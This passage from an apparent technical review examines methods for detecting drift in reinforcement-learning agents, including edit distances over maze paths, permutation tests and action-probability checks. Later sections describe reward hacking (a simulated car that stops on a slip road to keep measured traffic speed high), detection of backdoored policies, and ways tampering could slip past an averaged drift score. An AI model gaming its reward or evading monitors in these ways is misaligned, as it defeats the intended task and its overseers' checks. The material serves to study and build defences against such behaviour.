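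However, a reference of 300 episodes will not always be enough. An episode in HalfCheetah has 1,000 steps, and Greenberg and Mannor averaged the rewards over blocks of 25 steps, leaving 40 numbers per episode. The covariance matrix of these averages has 820 separate entries to estimate. With all 1,000 rewards it would have 500,500. The test has to invert this matrix, which would be impossible if it were estimated from only 300 episodes. A monitor that keeps more detail therefore needs a larger reference or extra assumptions, such as that rewards far apart in time are uncorrelated.

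Rare but normal behaviour also requires more data. If the agent takes a certain detour in 1% of episodes, the chance that the detour is missing from the reference is 37% with 100 episodes and 5% with 300. If the agent takes the detour only once in 1,000 episodes, the reference needs about 3,000 episodes to reduce that chance to 5%.

### What to log

The basic channels are states, actions and rewards. Lee and Shim use only states, and Greenberg and Mannor use only rewards. Either channel can be enough to detect some changes, but leaving out a channel makes other changes impossible to detect or to tell apart.

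If the log records visited states but not actions, a policy change can look the same as environment drift. At the start of the maze, an agent that always goes right would reach the same squares as often as the agent that mixes right and down if moving right succeeded with probability 0.59, slipped down with probability 0.31 and slipped up with probability 0.10.

The operator may not notice a new route if the log leaves out states. In the maze, a log of rewards shows only how many moves each episode took, and a clean run takes seven moves along either the first or the second row. Without rewards, the operator can't detect a change in the rewards or easily judge whether a new route is better or worse.

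The term "state" can also be misleading, because the log usually contains sensor readings, which may not match the true state. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the correct side. Later, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" at the start 70% of the time in both cases, so the starting observations look unchanged. The agent's later movements may reveal the problem, but an independent position sensor would show it immediately.

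Observations are best stored at full precision. Lee and Shim divide each of the four measurements in CartPole into ten ranges, which turns every state into one of 10,000 codes. The codes are convenient for comparing paths, but an operator who kept only the codes could not try different ranges later or feed the original observations back into the policy. The record of each episode should also include its time, policy version, exploration setting and starting condition, since the comparisons above depend on them.

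### Anchored and rolling references

An anchored reference stays the same until the operator replaces it. A rolling reference consists of the episodes just before the ones under test. Hinder and colleagues also describe growing references, which keep the old data and add the new. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on detecting drift in online retail data, uses both anchored and rolling references and notes that an anchored one takes much less computation.

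A rolling reference adapts to seasonal changes, but it can miss slow drift. In one CartPole experiment, Lee and Shim raised gravity from 3.0 to 4.4 in seven steps of 0.2 and compared each value only with the one before. Each step raised gravity by 5% to 7%, for a total increase of 47%. The table shows what each kind of reference would contain at the last step, assuming the same number of episodes at each value.

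| Reference | Gravity in the reference | Gravity now | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored | 3.0 | 4.4 | 47% |
| Growing | 3.6 on average | 4.4 | 22% |
| Rolling | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5% |

With the basic edit distance, four of the seven comparisons between neighbouring values were not significant at the 5% level, including the last two. Two of the other nine measures gave significant results for every comparison. Lee and Shim retrained the agent at each value and did not compare 3.0 with 4.4 directly.

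If each step moves the average drift score by one standard error of the difference between two batches, a two-sided test at the 5% level has only a 17% chance of detecting the change between neighbouring batches. The first and last batches differ by seven standard errors, which the test is almost certain to detect.

With a rolling reference, the monitor also has limited time to detect a sudden change. If it compares the latest 50 episodes with the 50 before them, then 100 episodes after the change both groups contain only changed behaviour, and comparing them can no longer reveal the change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows may miss rapid changes and small ones may miss gradual changes.

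An anchored reference has neither of these memory problems, but after a harmless change, such as a new floor covering, it will keep causing alarms until the operator replaces the reference. For a frozen agent, it makes sense to use an anchored reference as the main one and a rolling reference to help find when a change began.

### When the policy changes

A deliberate policy update normally requires a new reference, because the new policy is supposed to act differently. For a minor technical change, such as lower numerical precision, the operator can feed the recorded observations to both versions. If the action probabilities are practically identical, the operator can keep the old reference.

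A reference recorded after a policy update may include drift that began before the update. Suppose the delivery robot took the long route 90% of the time when its operator accepted it. A door on that route has since begun to stick, and the share has fallen to 80%. The operator then installs a new policy, which takes the long route 70% of the time. If the operator builds the new reference only from new episodes, 70% becomes normal and the drift caused by the door goes undetected.

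To prevent this, the operator can alternate between the old and new policies for a while, with the same mix of starting docks for each. The old policy's fall from 90% to 80% can't come from the update, so it points to a change in the building or the robot. With 200 episodes in each group, that fall gives z ≈ 2.8, enough to raise an alarm at the 1% level. The remaining difference, from 80% to 70%, is the effect of the update under current conditions. The operator should investigate the old policy's fall before accepting the new reference, and decide separately whether the update's effect is acceptable.

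The old reference is still useful afterwards. If each of ten updates lowers the share by three percentage points, none of them is likely to stand out in a comparison of 200 episodes with the previous 200. Together they lower the share from 90% to 60%, which would be easy to detect by comparing against the original reference.

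## Comparing the paths the agent takes

To detect drift, an operator needs to measure how much the paths in new episodes differ from those in the reference episodes. If every state has a label, the operator can write each path as a string of labels and compare two paths the way a spelling checker compares two words. Lee and Shim base their drift test on this idea. The comparison works for any reference policy, but some of the statistics used with it need correcting.

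### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i symbols of one string and the first j symbols of the other. If either part is empty, the distance is the length of the other part. Otherwise

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

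where c is 0 if the ith symbol of the first string equals the jth symbol of the second, and 1 if it does not. The three options stand for deleting a symbol, inserting one, and matching or replacing one.

The optimal path in the maze follows the top row to (0,3), then goes down to (2,3), right to (2,4) and down to the goal. If the agent slips down at (0,1) and then follows the arrows without another slip, its path is (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,3), (2,4), (3,4). The agent takes this path in about 2.6% of healthy episodes. The table shows the formula applied to the stretch from (0,1) to (1,3), with the optimal path in the rows and the slipped path in the columns.

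| | Nothing yet | (0,1) | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (0,2) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (0,3) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (1,3) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom right cell shows a distance of 2. The two edits replace (0,2) with (1,1) and (0,3) with (1,2). All the other squares match, so the complete paths are also 2 apart.

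Lee and Shim use ten measures, several of which are rescaled versions of one another. The similarities, unlike the distances, increase as paths become more alike. The last column gives the value of each measure for the slipped path.

| Measure | What it measures | Slipped path |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | Insertions, deletions and replacements | 2 |
| Levenshtein ratio | 1 minus the distance divided by the combined length | 0.875 |
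| Damerau-Levenshtein distance | The same edits, plus swapping two neighbours as a single edit | 2 |
| Damerau-Levenshtein similarity | 1 minus that distance divided by the longer length | 0.75 |
| Jaro similarity | Squares that match at nearly the same position, with a penalty for wrong order | 0.83 |
| Jaro-Winkler similarity | Jaro similarity, raised if the paths begin alike | 0.87 |
| Longest common subsequence | Squares shared in the same order, with gaps allowed | 6 |
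| Longest common substring | Squares shared in one unbroken run | 4 |
| Dynamic time warping | Total distance between matched squares when either path may pause | 3 |
| Time warping similarity | 1 / (1 + the warping distance) | 0.25 |

The time warping distance adds one unit for each grid step between two matched squares, so, unlike Levenshtein distance, it treats neighbouring squares as more alike than distant ones. It also ignores pauses. If an agent slips into a wall and stays put for a move, the pause adds one edit to the Levenshtein distance but nothing to the time warping distance.

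### The maze experiment

The test has four steps:

1. Run the agent for 1,000 episodes in the original maze and record the squares it visits.
2. For each square on the optimal path, take the rest of the optimal path from that square onwards and the rest of the episode from the same square onwards. Compute the chosen measure between the two remainders.
3. Alter the transition probabilities, run the agent again with the same policy, and repeat step 2.
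4. Compare the mean of the new values with the mean of the original ones.

A single episode therefore produces several values. The slipped path above has a distance of 2 when counted from (0,0) or (0,1), and 0 when counted from (1,3) or any later square. It never visits (0,2) or (0,3), so it has no value for those squares.

For step 4, Lee and Shim use Welch's t-test, which does not assume that the two groups have equal variances. With means m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and n₁ and n₂ values in the groups, the test statistic is

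t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

A large t in either direction gives a small p-value, and they count p below 0.05 as a detection.

To simulate drift, they add a random number to every transition probability and rescale the results to sum to one. The random numbers have a mean of zero, and their variance, the "noise level", runs from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1. Even the lowest non-zero level is a severe change, because a variance of 0.1 means a standard deviation of about 0.32, three times the original chance of slipping to one side. Many of the altered probabilities would be negative, and the researchers do not explain in their description of the method how they dealt with that.

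One run of the experiment used the fixed optimal policy, and the other used a policy that chooses at random but favours better actions. Changes were detected in 37 of the 40 combinations of measure and noise level with the fixed policy, and in 32 of the 40 with the random policy. Recall, the share of real changes that a measure detected, ranged from 0.625 for Jaro similarity to 1.000 for the Levenshtein ratio, Jaro-Winkler similarity and time warping similarity. None of the measures raised a false alarm.

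The absence of false alarms doesn't support Lee and Shim's conclusion that an operator can be highly confident when the system reports no drift. A low false alarm rate is a reason to trust an alarm, but confidence in a report of no drift depends on recall, and Jaro similarity reported no drift in three of the eight altered mazes.

### Closer to the optimum and still drifting

One might expect the agent to stray further from the optimal path as the noise increases, and Lee and Shim describe the results that way. Their mean Levenshtein distances look different:

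| Noise level | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2.65 | 2.75 | 2.19 | 3.05 | 2.73 |
| Random policy | 3.21 | 3.32 | 3.17 | 3.10 | 2.83 |

At a noise level of 0.2, the agent with the fixed policy kept closer to the optimal path than it had in the original maze. With the random policy, it was closest at the highest noise level. This is probably because a random alteration can help the agent as well as hinder it. It can make some slips less likely, or make them carry the agent towards the goal. The noise level determines how large the alterations tend to be, and the algorithm draws only one altered maze per level.

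The t-test still flagged the fixed policy's maze at 0.2, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶², because it detects any difference from the baseline mean, in either direction. A monitor that raised an alarm only when episodes were too far from the optimal path would have missed this change.

The measures are hard to rank from the same tables. Damerau-Levenshtein distance allows every edit that Levenshtein distance allows and one more, so it is never larger for the same pair of paths. Yet at a noise level of 0.2, the published means are 2.75 for Damerau-Levenshtein and 2.19 for Levenshtein. Lee and Shim must have computed the two from different episodes, and probably from differently altered mazes. A recall of 0.875 differs from one of 1.000 by one missed change out of eight, and some measures may have had easier changes to detect.

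### Working backwards from the p-values

Lee and Shim do not report how many values went into each t-test, but one can calculate the number from the means, spreads and p-values they publish. The results below are calculated this way for two of the tests at a noise level of 0.1, and are not Lee and Shim's own findings. Their tables have a column headed "Std", which would normally mean the standard deviation. The results are given under that reading and also under the assumption that the column contains variances.

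| Measure | Published p-value | Values per group if "Std" is a standard deviation | Values per group if "Std" is a variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein ratio | 0.036 | about 260 | about 5,000 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.36 | about 120,000 | about 5,000 |

Both tests used the same number of baseline episodes, so only the second reading makes sense. On that reading, nearly all the fixed-policy tests would have had between 3,600 and 6,000 values per group, and the tests without drift about 2,500. In each test without drift, the two group means also average to the baseline mean of the main experiment, so the groups seem to be two halves of the baseline values.

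The roughly 5,000 values come from 1,000 episodes, so each episode contributes about five, and values from the same episode overlap heavily, as the slipped path showed. But a t-test assumes that its values are independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, calls treating dependent observations as independent "pseudoreplication". Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, describe the result as an artificially inflated sample size.

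How much this matters depends on the correlation ρ between values from the same episode. With m values per episode, n values carry about as much information about the mean as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For Levenshtein distance at a noise level of 0.1, the published p-value is 0.00035. If ρ is 0.5, the 5,000 values are worth about 1,700, and the p-value rises to about 0.04. If ρ is 1, they are worth 1,000, and it rises to about 0.11, which would no longer count as a detection. The result at 0.2 is far more robust. Its p-value stays below 10⁻¹² even in the worst case. So the test probably did detect the larger differences, and the borderline ones are doubtful.

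Dependence also raises the false alarm rate. With five values per episode and a ρ of 0.5, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 26%. The published results can't rule this out. Lee and Shim report no false alarms in 10 cases for each measure, but a measure with a true rate of 26% would have about a 5% chance of that result (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Even the figure of 10 seems too high. It matches the number of measures, but the tables show only three no-drift tests for any one measure, one with the fixed policy and two with the random policy. Zero false alarms in three tests is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 63%.

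For the random policy, the mean Damerau-Levenshtein distance without drift is 2.62 in the main experiment, but 3.37 and 3.41 for the two sets of episodes in the separate check for false alarms, which also has no drift. The two sets have similar means, but comparing either with the main baseline would have signalled drift at once. Perhaps the policy's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, differed between the two experiments.

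### Changes that one reference path hides

The maze test reduces every episode to its distance from one path, a limitation that better statistics would not remove. Two very different batches can have the same mean distance. For example, the mean is 2 if every episode is at distance 2, but also if half are at distance 0 and half at distance 4.

A test that compared the whole distribution of distances would separate those two batches, but it can miss other changes. Call the optimal path R and the slipped path from the first example A. Let B be the path of an agent that slips right at (0,3) and continues down the last column: (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (0,3), (0,4), (1,4), (2,4), (3,4). Like A, it is two replacements away from R. Suppose the agent takes R in 80% of episodes and A in the other 20%, and after a change it takes B instead of A. In both periods, 80% of episodes are at distance 0 and 20%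 are at distance 2, so no test based on distance from R could detect the change, however many episodes it had.

Comparing episodes with one another solves the problem, because A and B are four edits apart. The average distance between two randomly chosen old episodes is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.64, and it is the same for two new ones. The average distance between an old episode and a new one is 0.32 + 0.32 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.80. The average distance is larger between the sets than within them, which would not happen if both sets came from the same distribution.

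A theorem supports this approach. It compares three pairs of episodes, with two episodes drawn from the first distribution, two from the second, and one from each. If the distance within each pair follows the same distribution, the two underlying distributions are identical. *Extending Characterizations of Multivariate Laws via Distance Distributions* (Betken, Marjanovic and Proksch, 2025) credits the original result to Maa, Pearl and Bartoszyński and extends it to a wider class of distances between points in continuous space. Maze paths are discrete, but according to *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), the original result holds in general for discrete distributions.

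The theorem is about entire distributions of distances, so a test that compares only their means, such as a t-test, could miss a difference. Distance-based tests may also miss differences when episodes are long. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Zhu and Shao, 2019) proves this for several popular tests when each observation consists of very many numbers. If the individual numbers have the same distributions in both groups and only the relationships between them differ, these tests fail to detect the difference even with more data. The proofs don't cover edit distances, but a robot's trajectory can easily contain thousands of numbers, so a pairwise test may not detect every change in it.

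### The CartPole experiment

In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, Lee and Shim compare episodes with one another. They represent each episode as a string of codes, which they get by sorting the four measurements into ten ranges of equal width.

The ranges affect what counts as a difference. If the ranges for the pole's angle were two degrees wide, a change from 1.9 to 2.1 degrees would count as a full replacement, while a change from 0.1 to 1.9 degrees would not count at all. Levenshtein distance also partly measures how long the agent kept the pole up, because turning an episode of 200 steps into one of 500 takes at least 300 insertions. The ratio and the similarities correct for this to some extent.

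For each pair of neighbouring settings, the researchers pool the distances within the two sets and use Welch's t-test to compare them with the distances between the sets. They make seven comparisons for gravity and seven for pole length, which they increase from 0.5 to 1.9 in steps of 0.2. Reported recall ranges from 0.571 for Levenshtein distance to 1.000 for Damerau-Levenshtein similarity and time warping similarity. The count for the longest common subsequence includes a comparison with a p-value of 0.51, apparently marked as significant by mistake, so its recall should be 0.714 instead of the reported 0.786.

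Lee and Shim credit Damerau-Levenshtein's good results to its treatment of swaps, which they say occur often in an agent's episodes, but their gravity results suggest otherwise. At a gravity of 3.0, the mean distance is 252.2 with swaps and 252.6 without, and they remark there that swaps are probably infrequent.

One of the 20 tests without drift gave a false alarm, using the longest common substring. But these tests were probably not the same as the drift tests. Their p-values imply about 1,225 distances on each side, which is the number of pairs among 50 episodes. Two sets of 50 would give 2,500 pairs between the sets. These tests seem to have compared the distances within one set with the distances within the other, so they don't measure how often false alarms occur when distances within a set are compared with distances between sets.

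Pairwise distances are not independent either, because each of the 50 episodes in a set appears in 49 of the set's pairs, so one odd episode raises 49 distances. The t-test's formula doesn't account for this dependence, whichever distances are compared. If the test compares one set's internal distances with the other's, false alarms become more likely. If it compares within-set with between-set distances, the odd episode raises both and much of its effect cancels out.

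It is better to keep all the pairs and replace the t-test than to use each episode in only one pair. Using each episode once would make the distances independent, but *A two-sample test based on averaged Wilcoxon rank sums over interpoint distances* (2024) advises against it because a test that uses all the distances will generally have much more power.

### Retrained networks

The larger problem with the CartPole experiment is that Lee and Shim retrain the network for every setting, so a detection may result from the retraining rather than from a change in the environment.

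Retraining alone can change behaviour a great deal. In an early demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) splits ten training runs on the simulated robot HalfCheetah into two groups of five. All ten runs used identical settings and differed only in their random seeds, yet the average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

More recent results on how much training runs differ are mixed. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies policies that may abstain from acting, reports three training runs with the same reward objective that scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on one behavioural measure. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two objectives under study. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which studies robot arms that learn from human examples, tested the same trained policy repeatedly and also compared policies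 trained with different seeds. For the robot model SmolVLA, policies trained with different seeds differed in whether the arm started moving at all. For another model, π0.5, the paper found no detectable difference between seeds.

Retraining seems to have mattered in CartPole too. At a gravity of 3.0, episodes are on average 253 edits apart in the drift experiment but about 400 apart in the test without drift. That gap of almost 150 edits is more than nine times the largest difference between neighbouring gravity values in the drift experiment. Lee and Shim do not comment on it, but the most likely explanation is that the two sets of episodes came from separately trained networks. If so, training a network twice in the same environment changed its behaviour far more than a small change in gravity did.

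The fix is to train one network, freeze it, and run it in both the old and the new environment. Greenberg and Mannor did this with HalfCheetah, recording 5,000 episodes from the same agent in each altered environment, so any difference beyond chance must come from the environment. The same reasoning applies to a deployed agent as long as nobody updates its policy.

### Shuffling whole episodes

A permutation test can replace the t-test. It needs no formula for the spread of the distances, because it measures that spread by shuffling the data:

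1. Compute the edit distance between every two episodes, old and new.
2. Calculate the drift score T, which is the mean distance between the sets minus the average of the two mean distances within them.
3. Put all the episodes in one pool, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate T again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and count how often the shuffled score is at least as large as the real one.

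If nothing has changed, the real division into old and new is just one of many equally likely divisions, so its score should not stand out. *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives the usual formula for the p-value after L random shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a score of at least T) / (L + 1)

If 4 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real division, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the real division itself, so the p-value can never be zero.

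The test can work with few episodes. Suppose five reference episodes are all clean runs along the first row of the maze, and five new episodes are all clean runs along the second. The distance is 3 between any old and any new episode and 0 within each set, so T is 3. There are 252 ways to divide ten episodes into two groups of five, and only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a score that high. An exact test that goes through all 252 would therefore give p = 2/252, or about 0.008. With four episodes on each side, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.029, so a test at the 1% level could never raise an alarm.

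Computing time is rarely an obstacle, because the distances between episodes only need to be calculated once. Fifty old and fifty new episodes form 4,950 pairs, and comparing two episodes of 500 steps means filling in a table of 250,000 cells. Reshuffling the old and new labels doesn't change these distances, and *Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem* (2024) describes an algorithm that reuses them for every reshuffle.

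Episodes should be shuffled whole because the steps within an episode depend on one another. Moving single steps between groups would destroy that dependence and make the scores look less variable than they are. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this kind of shuffle whole-block exchangeability, in which each block of data moves as a unit and keeps its internal order. *Multi-level block permutation* reports that shuffling by blocks controls false positives even when observations depend strongly on one another, but reduces power somewhat. Shuffling is more complicated for an agent that runs without separate episodes. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) shows that in a Markov decision process only some rearrangements of single steps are allowed, because each action must still lead to the state that follows it.

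Blocks can also handle different starting conditions. If the delivery robot now starts more often from dock B, the operator can shuffle episodes only with others from the same dock. The operator must also calculate the score by dock, for example by summing a separate T for each one. The change in the mix of docks would then no longer cause an alarm.

A permutation test does not remove the CartPole confound, because it doesn't show whether a difference comes from the policy or the environment. This limitation also applies while the agent is still learning. In *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) convert trajectories into lists of numbers with a neural network and use a permutation test to compare each round of training with the one before. With this test, they don't have to set a threshold by hand, which would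 be difficult because a suitable value varies between environments. But their policy changes after every round, so the two sets of trajectories can differ even if the environment is the same. They rely on behaviour becoming fairly stable once the policy has converged.

How long that takes is uncertain. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines permutation tests on groups of agents that learn together. In one setting, 99.0% of results were significant in the first part of training, 8.1% in the middle and 11.8% in the last part. The last figure is still well above the rate expected by chance, and the paper attributes part of the excess to policies that had not settled.

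## Comparing actions and transitions step by step

An operator who compares whole paths can't distinguish a change in the policy from a change in the environment, because either can alter the paths. If the log contains actions as well as states, the operator can check the agent's choices and the environment's responses separately.

### The probability of a trajectory

In a Markov decision process, the probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, s₀, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the state that follows. Taking logarithms turns this product into sums:

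log p(trajectory) = log p(s₀) + Σ log π(a | s) + Σ log P(s′ | s, a)

The action sum, Σ log π(a | s), contains only the policy's probabilities, while the transition sum, Σ log P(s′ | s, a), contains only the environment's. Take the maze agent that goes right at the start with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3, and follows the arrows everywhere else. If it goes down to (1,0), tries to go right and slips down to (2,0), the action sum is log 0.3 + log 1, or about −1.2, and the transition sum is log 0.8 + log 0.1, or about −2.5. By comparing each sum with its usual range, the operator can tell whether a trajectory is unusual because of the agent's choices or because of the transitions that followed.

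A frozen policy can fail a test of its actions only by false alarm, because it responds to each input as before even if the floor gets slipperier. A faulty sensor doesn't change this, as long as the log contains the readings that the policy received. If the position sensor reads one column too far left, an agent at (2,4) receives the reading (2,3) and goes right, as the policy prescribes for that reading. The fault shows up in the transition sum, because the reading then stays at (2,3) eight times out of ten, whereas in the reference maze a move right from (2,3) never leaves the agent there.

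Testing the actions therefore does not help detect environment drift if the operator knows the policy exactly. It is useful after a software update that should not have changed the agent's choices, while the agent is still learning, or when someone may have tampered with the policy. It also helps an operator who rents a black-box agent, because the supplier might replace the policy without notice.

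### Testing a hypothesised policy

If the policy is deterministic, the operator can feed the recorded inputs to a copy of the accepted version and check that the actions match. Apart from rounding differences, a single mismatch shows a change. A policy that chooses at random is harder to test. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) points out that an observer can't reject a hypothesis outright if it gave every observed action a positive probability.

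*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a statistical test for this situation. Its example is an agent with three possible actions and a hypothesised policy whose probabilities change at every step.

| Step | Hypothesised probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
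| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |

The paper does not resolve the example, but it is small enough to calculate. The five actions together have a probability of 0.00048 under the hypothesis. The probabilities of all sequences no more likely than this one sum to a p-value of about 0.006, so a test at the 1% level would already reject the hypothesis.

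The action sum can miss some changes, however. If a robot normally chooses between two routes with equal probability, every choice adds log 0.5 to the sum, so the sum would stay the same if the robot began to take the left-hand route every time. Counting how often it takes each route would reveal the change.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy deal with this by combining several scores. One is the probability of the action taken divided by the probability of the likeliest action, averaged over time. Another is the overlap between the frequencies of the actions and their average hypothesised probabilities, which would detect the robot's switch to the left-hand route. The test then works as follows:

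1. At every step, draw a simulated action from the hypothesised policy, given the same history.
2. Calculate the scores for the real actions and for the simulated ones, and average the difference over time.
3. Replace the real actions with further simulated sequences, to learn how large the difference is when the hypothesis is true.
4. Fit a curve to these simulated differences and reject the hypothesis if the real difference lies far out in its tails.

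The procedure needs no formula for the distribution of the scores. It approximates the p-value in an unusual way, dividing the height of the fitted curve at the observed difference by its height at the peak. For a normal curve, this ratio falls to 0.01 at about 3.0 standard deviations, where the ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.0024. At a nominal 1% level, the test therefore rejects a hypothesis less readily than an ordinary two-sided test would.

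Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, and the hypothesis was correct in half of them. The agents chose among 2, 10 or 20 actions with probabilities that varied randomly from step to step. With most combinations of scores, the test made the correct decision at nearly 100% of the steps. The overlap score did badly on its own when the hypothesis was wrong, because all the random policies used each action about equally often in the long run and their overall frequencies looked the same.

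The results were less consistent for agents that responded to each other in 78 small games. The test rarely rejected correct hypotheses, but it failed to reject some wrong ones. Some of these policies were decision trees, in which each branch is a response to a particular action by the other player. If the other player never took that action, no test of the observed actions could check the branch. Accuracy improved considerably when the other player acted at random. Similarly, if an update changed only the maze agent's arrow at (4,0), the operator would have to wait thousands of episodes to see the difference. Feeding (4,0) directly to both versions of the policy would reveal it at once.

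Choosing the most plausible of several candidate policies would answer a different question. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) explains that Bayesian methods for doing this give only the relative likelihood of the candidates, so the most likely one may still be wrong.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted policy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, proposed an early benchmark for detecting harmful policies by comparing them with a trusted one. They studied reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the reward it was given but does badly at the task its designers intended. In one simulation, a car learned to stop on a motorway slip road and never merge. This kept the average speed of traffic high, which was what the reward measured, but left the car's passengers stuck.

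People had verified that the trusted policy had "acceptable (but not maximal) reward", so it was explicitly not optimal. The detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would give in the same state. Because both policies receive the same input, a difference in the environment can't by itself produce a distance between them.

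One of the measures is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as half the sum of (√p − √q)² over all actions, where p and q are the two policies' probabilities. It is 0 if the policies agree and 1 if they have no action in common. If the trusted policy takes two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the unknown policy takes them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is about 0.07. The detector reduces the distances from a run to a single score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The table shows the AUROC of both scores for four traffic tasks and a simulation of public-health policy during the COVID-19 pandemic.

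| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies | Problematic | Mean distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, only part of the road measured | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of travel time | 23 | 7 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

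An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, so neither score is reliable across all five tasks. The numbers are also imprecise. The COVID-19 task has only 42 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so 88.1% means the detector ranked 37 of them correctly.

The task is also harder than drift detection. Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, so even the acceptable policies differed from the trusted one, and the detector had to identify which differences were harmful. The distance between action probabilities does not measure harm. A drift monitor only has to detect that the policy has changed, and an unchanged policy would have a distance of zero from the reference.

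### BehaviorGuard's drift score

*BehaviorGuard* also monitors action probabilities, but it does not compare them state by state. At each step t, its drift score is

½ Σₖ ((pₜₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε))²

where pₜₖ is the current probability of action k, μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The detector then combines the average score over a run with the share of steps whose scores would be rare in clean runs. The threshold is the 95th percentile of this combined score in clean runs, so about one clean run in twenty would exceed it.

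*BehaviorGuard* reports an AUROC above 0.90 on each of four Atari games. It can also intervene while the agent is running. If the drift score stays above its threshold for five consecutive steps, the system replaces the agent's action half the time with the most common action at that point in clean runs. In Breakout, an attack reduced the average return from 445 to 33, and the intervention raised it to 518. The extra computation added about 18% to the running time.

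The main weakness is that μₖ and σₖ are calculated over all the states in the clean runs together. Suppose a robot turns left with probability 0.9 in corridors and 0.1 at junctions, and normally spends 90% of its steps in corridors and the rest at junctions. The probability of a left turn then has a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.24. Leaving out ε, the drift score is 0.11 in a corridor and 9 at a junction, for an average of 1.0. If building work sends the robot through junctions on half its steps, the average rises to about 4.6, even though the policy has not changed.

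The same averaging can hide tampering. If someone altered the robot so that it turned left with probability 0.9 at junctions too, the average score would fall to 0.11. The single-agent version of the detector raises an alarm only for high scores, so it would miss this change. An operator with a copy of the accepted policy can avoid both errors by comparing the probabilities in each state.

It is also unclear how well the detector works before an attacker uses the trigger. A backdoored policy is supposed to look clean until then, but the paper reports small, detectable shifts in its action probabilities. The paper also notes that the clean statistics may need recalibrating when conditions change, and that the detector has not yet been tested against attackers who deliberately keep the drift score low.

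### When predicted actions stop matching

An operator without access to the policy can fit a model that predicts the agent's actions. *Detecting Environment Drift in Reinforcement Learning Using a Gaussian Process* (Fang and Zdun, 2024) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from recorded examples and gives more weight to those similar to the current case. The paper's method, GPAction, monitors the mean squared error between the predicted and actual actions and treats a rise as a sign of environment drift.

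The prediction error can rise even when the policy is frozen, probably because the Gaussian process only approximates the policy and is accurate only for inputs like those in the reference data. For example, suppose a balancing robot corrects a lean of x degrees with a force of −2x, and its lean in the reference data was always between −1 and 1. If a heavier load makes it lean by 3 degrees, it responds with a force of −6. Far from its examples, a standard Gaussian process predicts something close to the average force, which is about 0, so the squared error is about 36.

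Fang and Zdun tested GPAction in four environments with continuous actions and report that it detected drift better than three other methods. In a further comparison, errors in predicted actions separated normal from changed conditions more clearly than the errors of a Gaussian process that predicted states. GPAction may therefore be a good alarm for environment drift, but a rising error does not show that the policy has changed.

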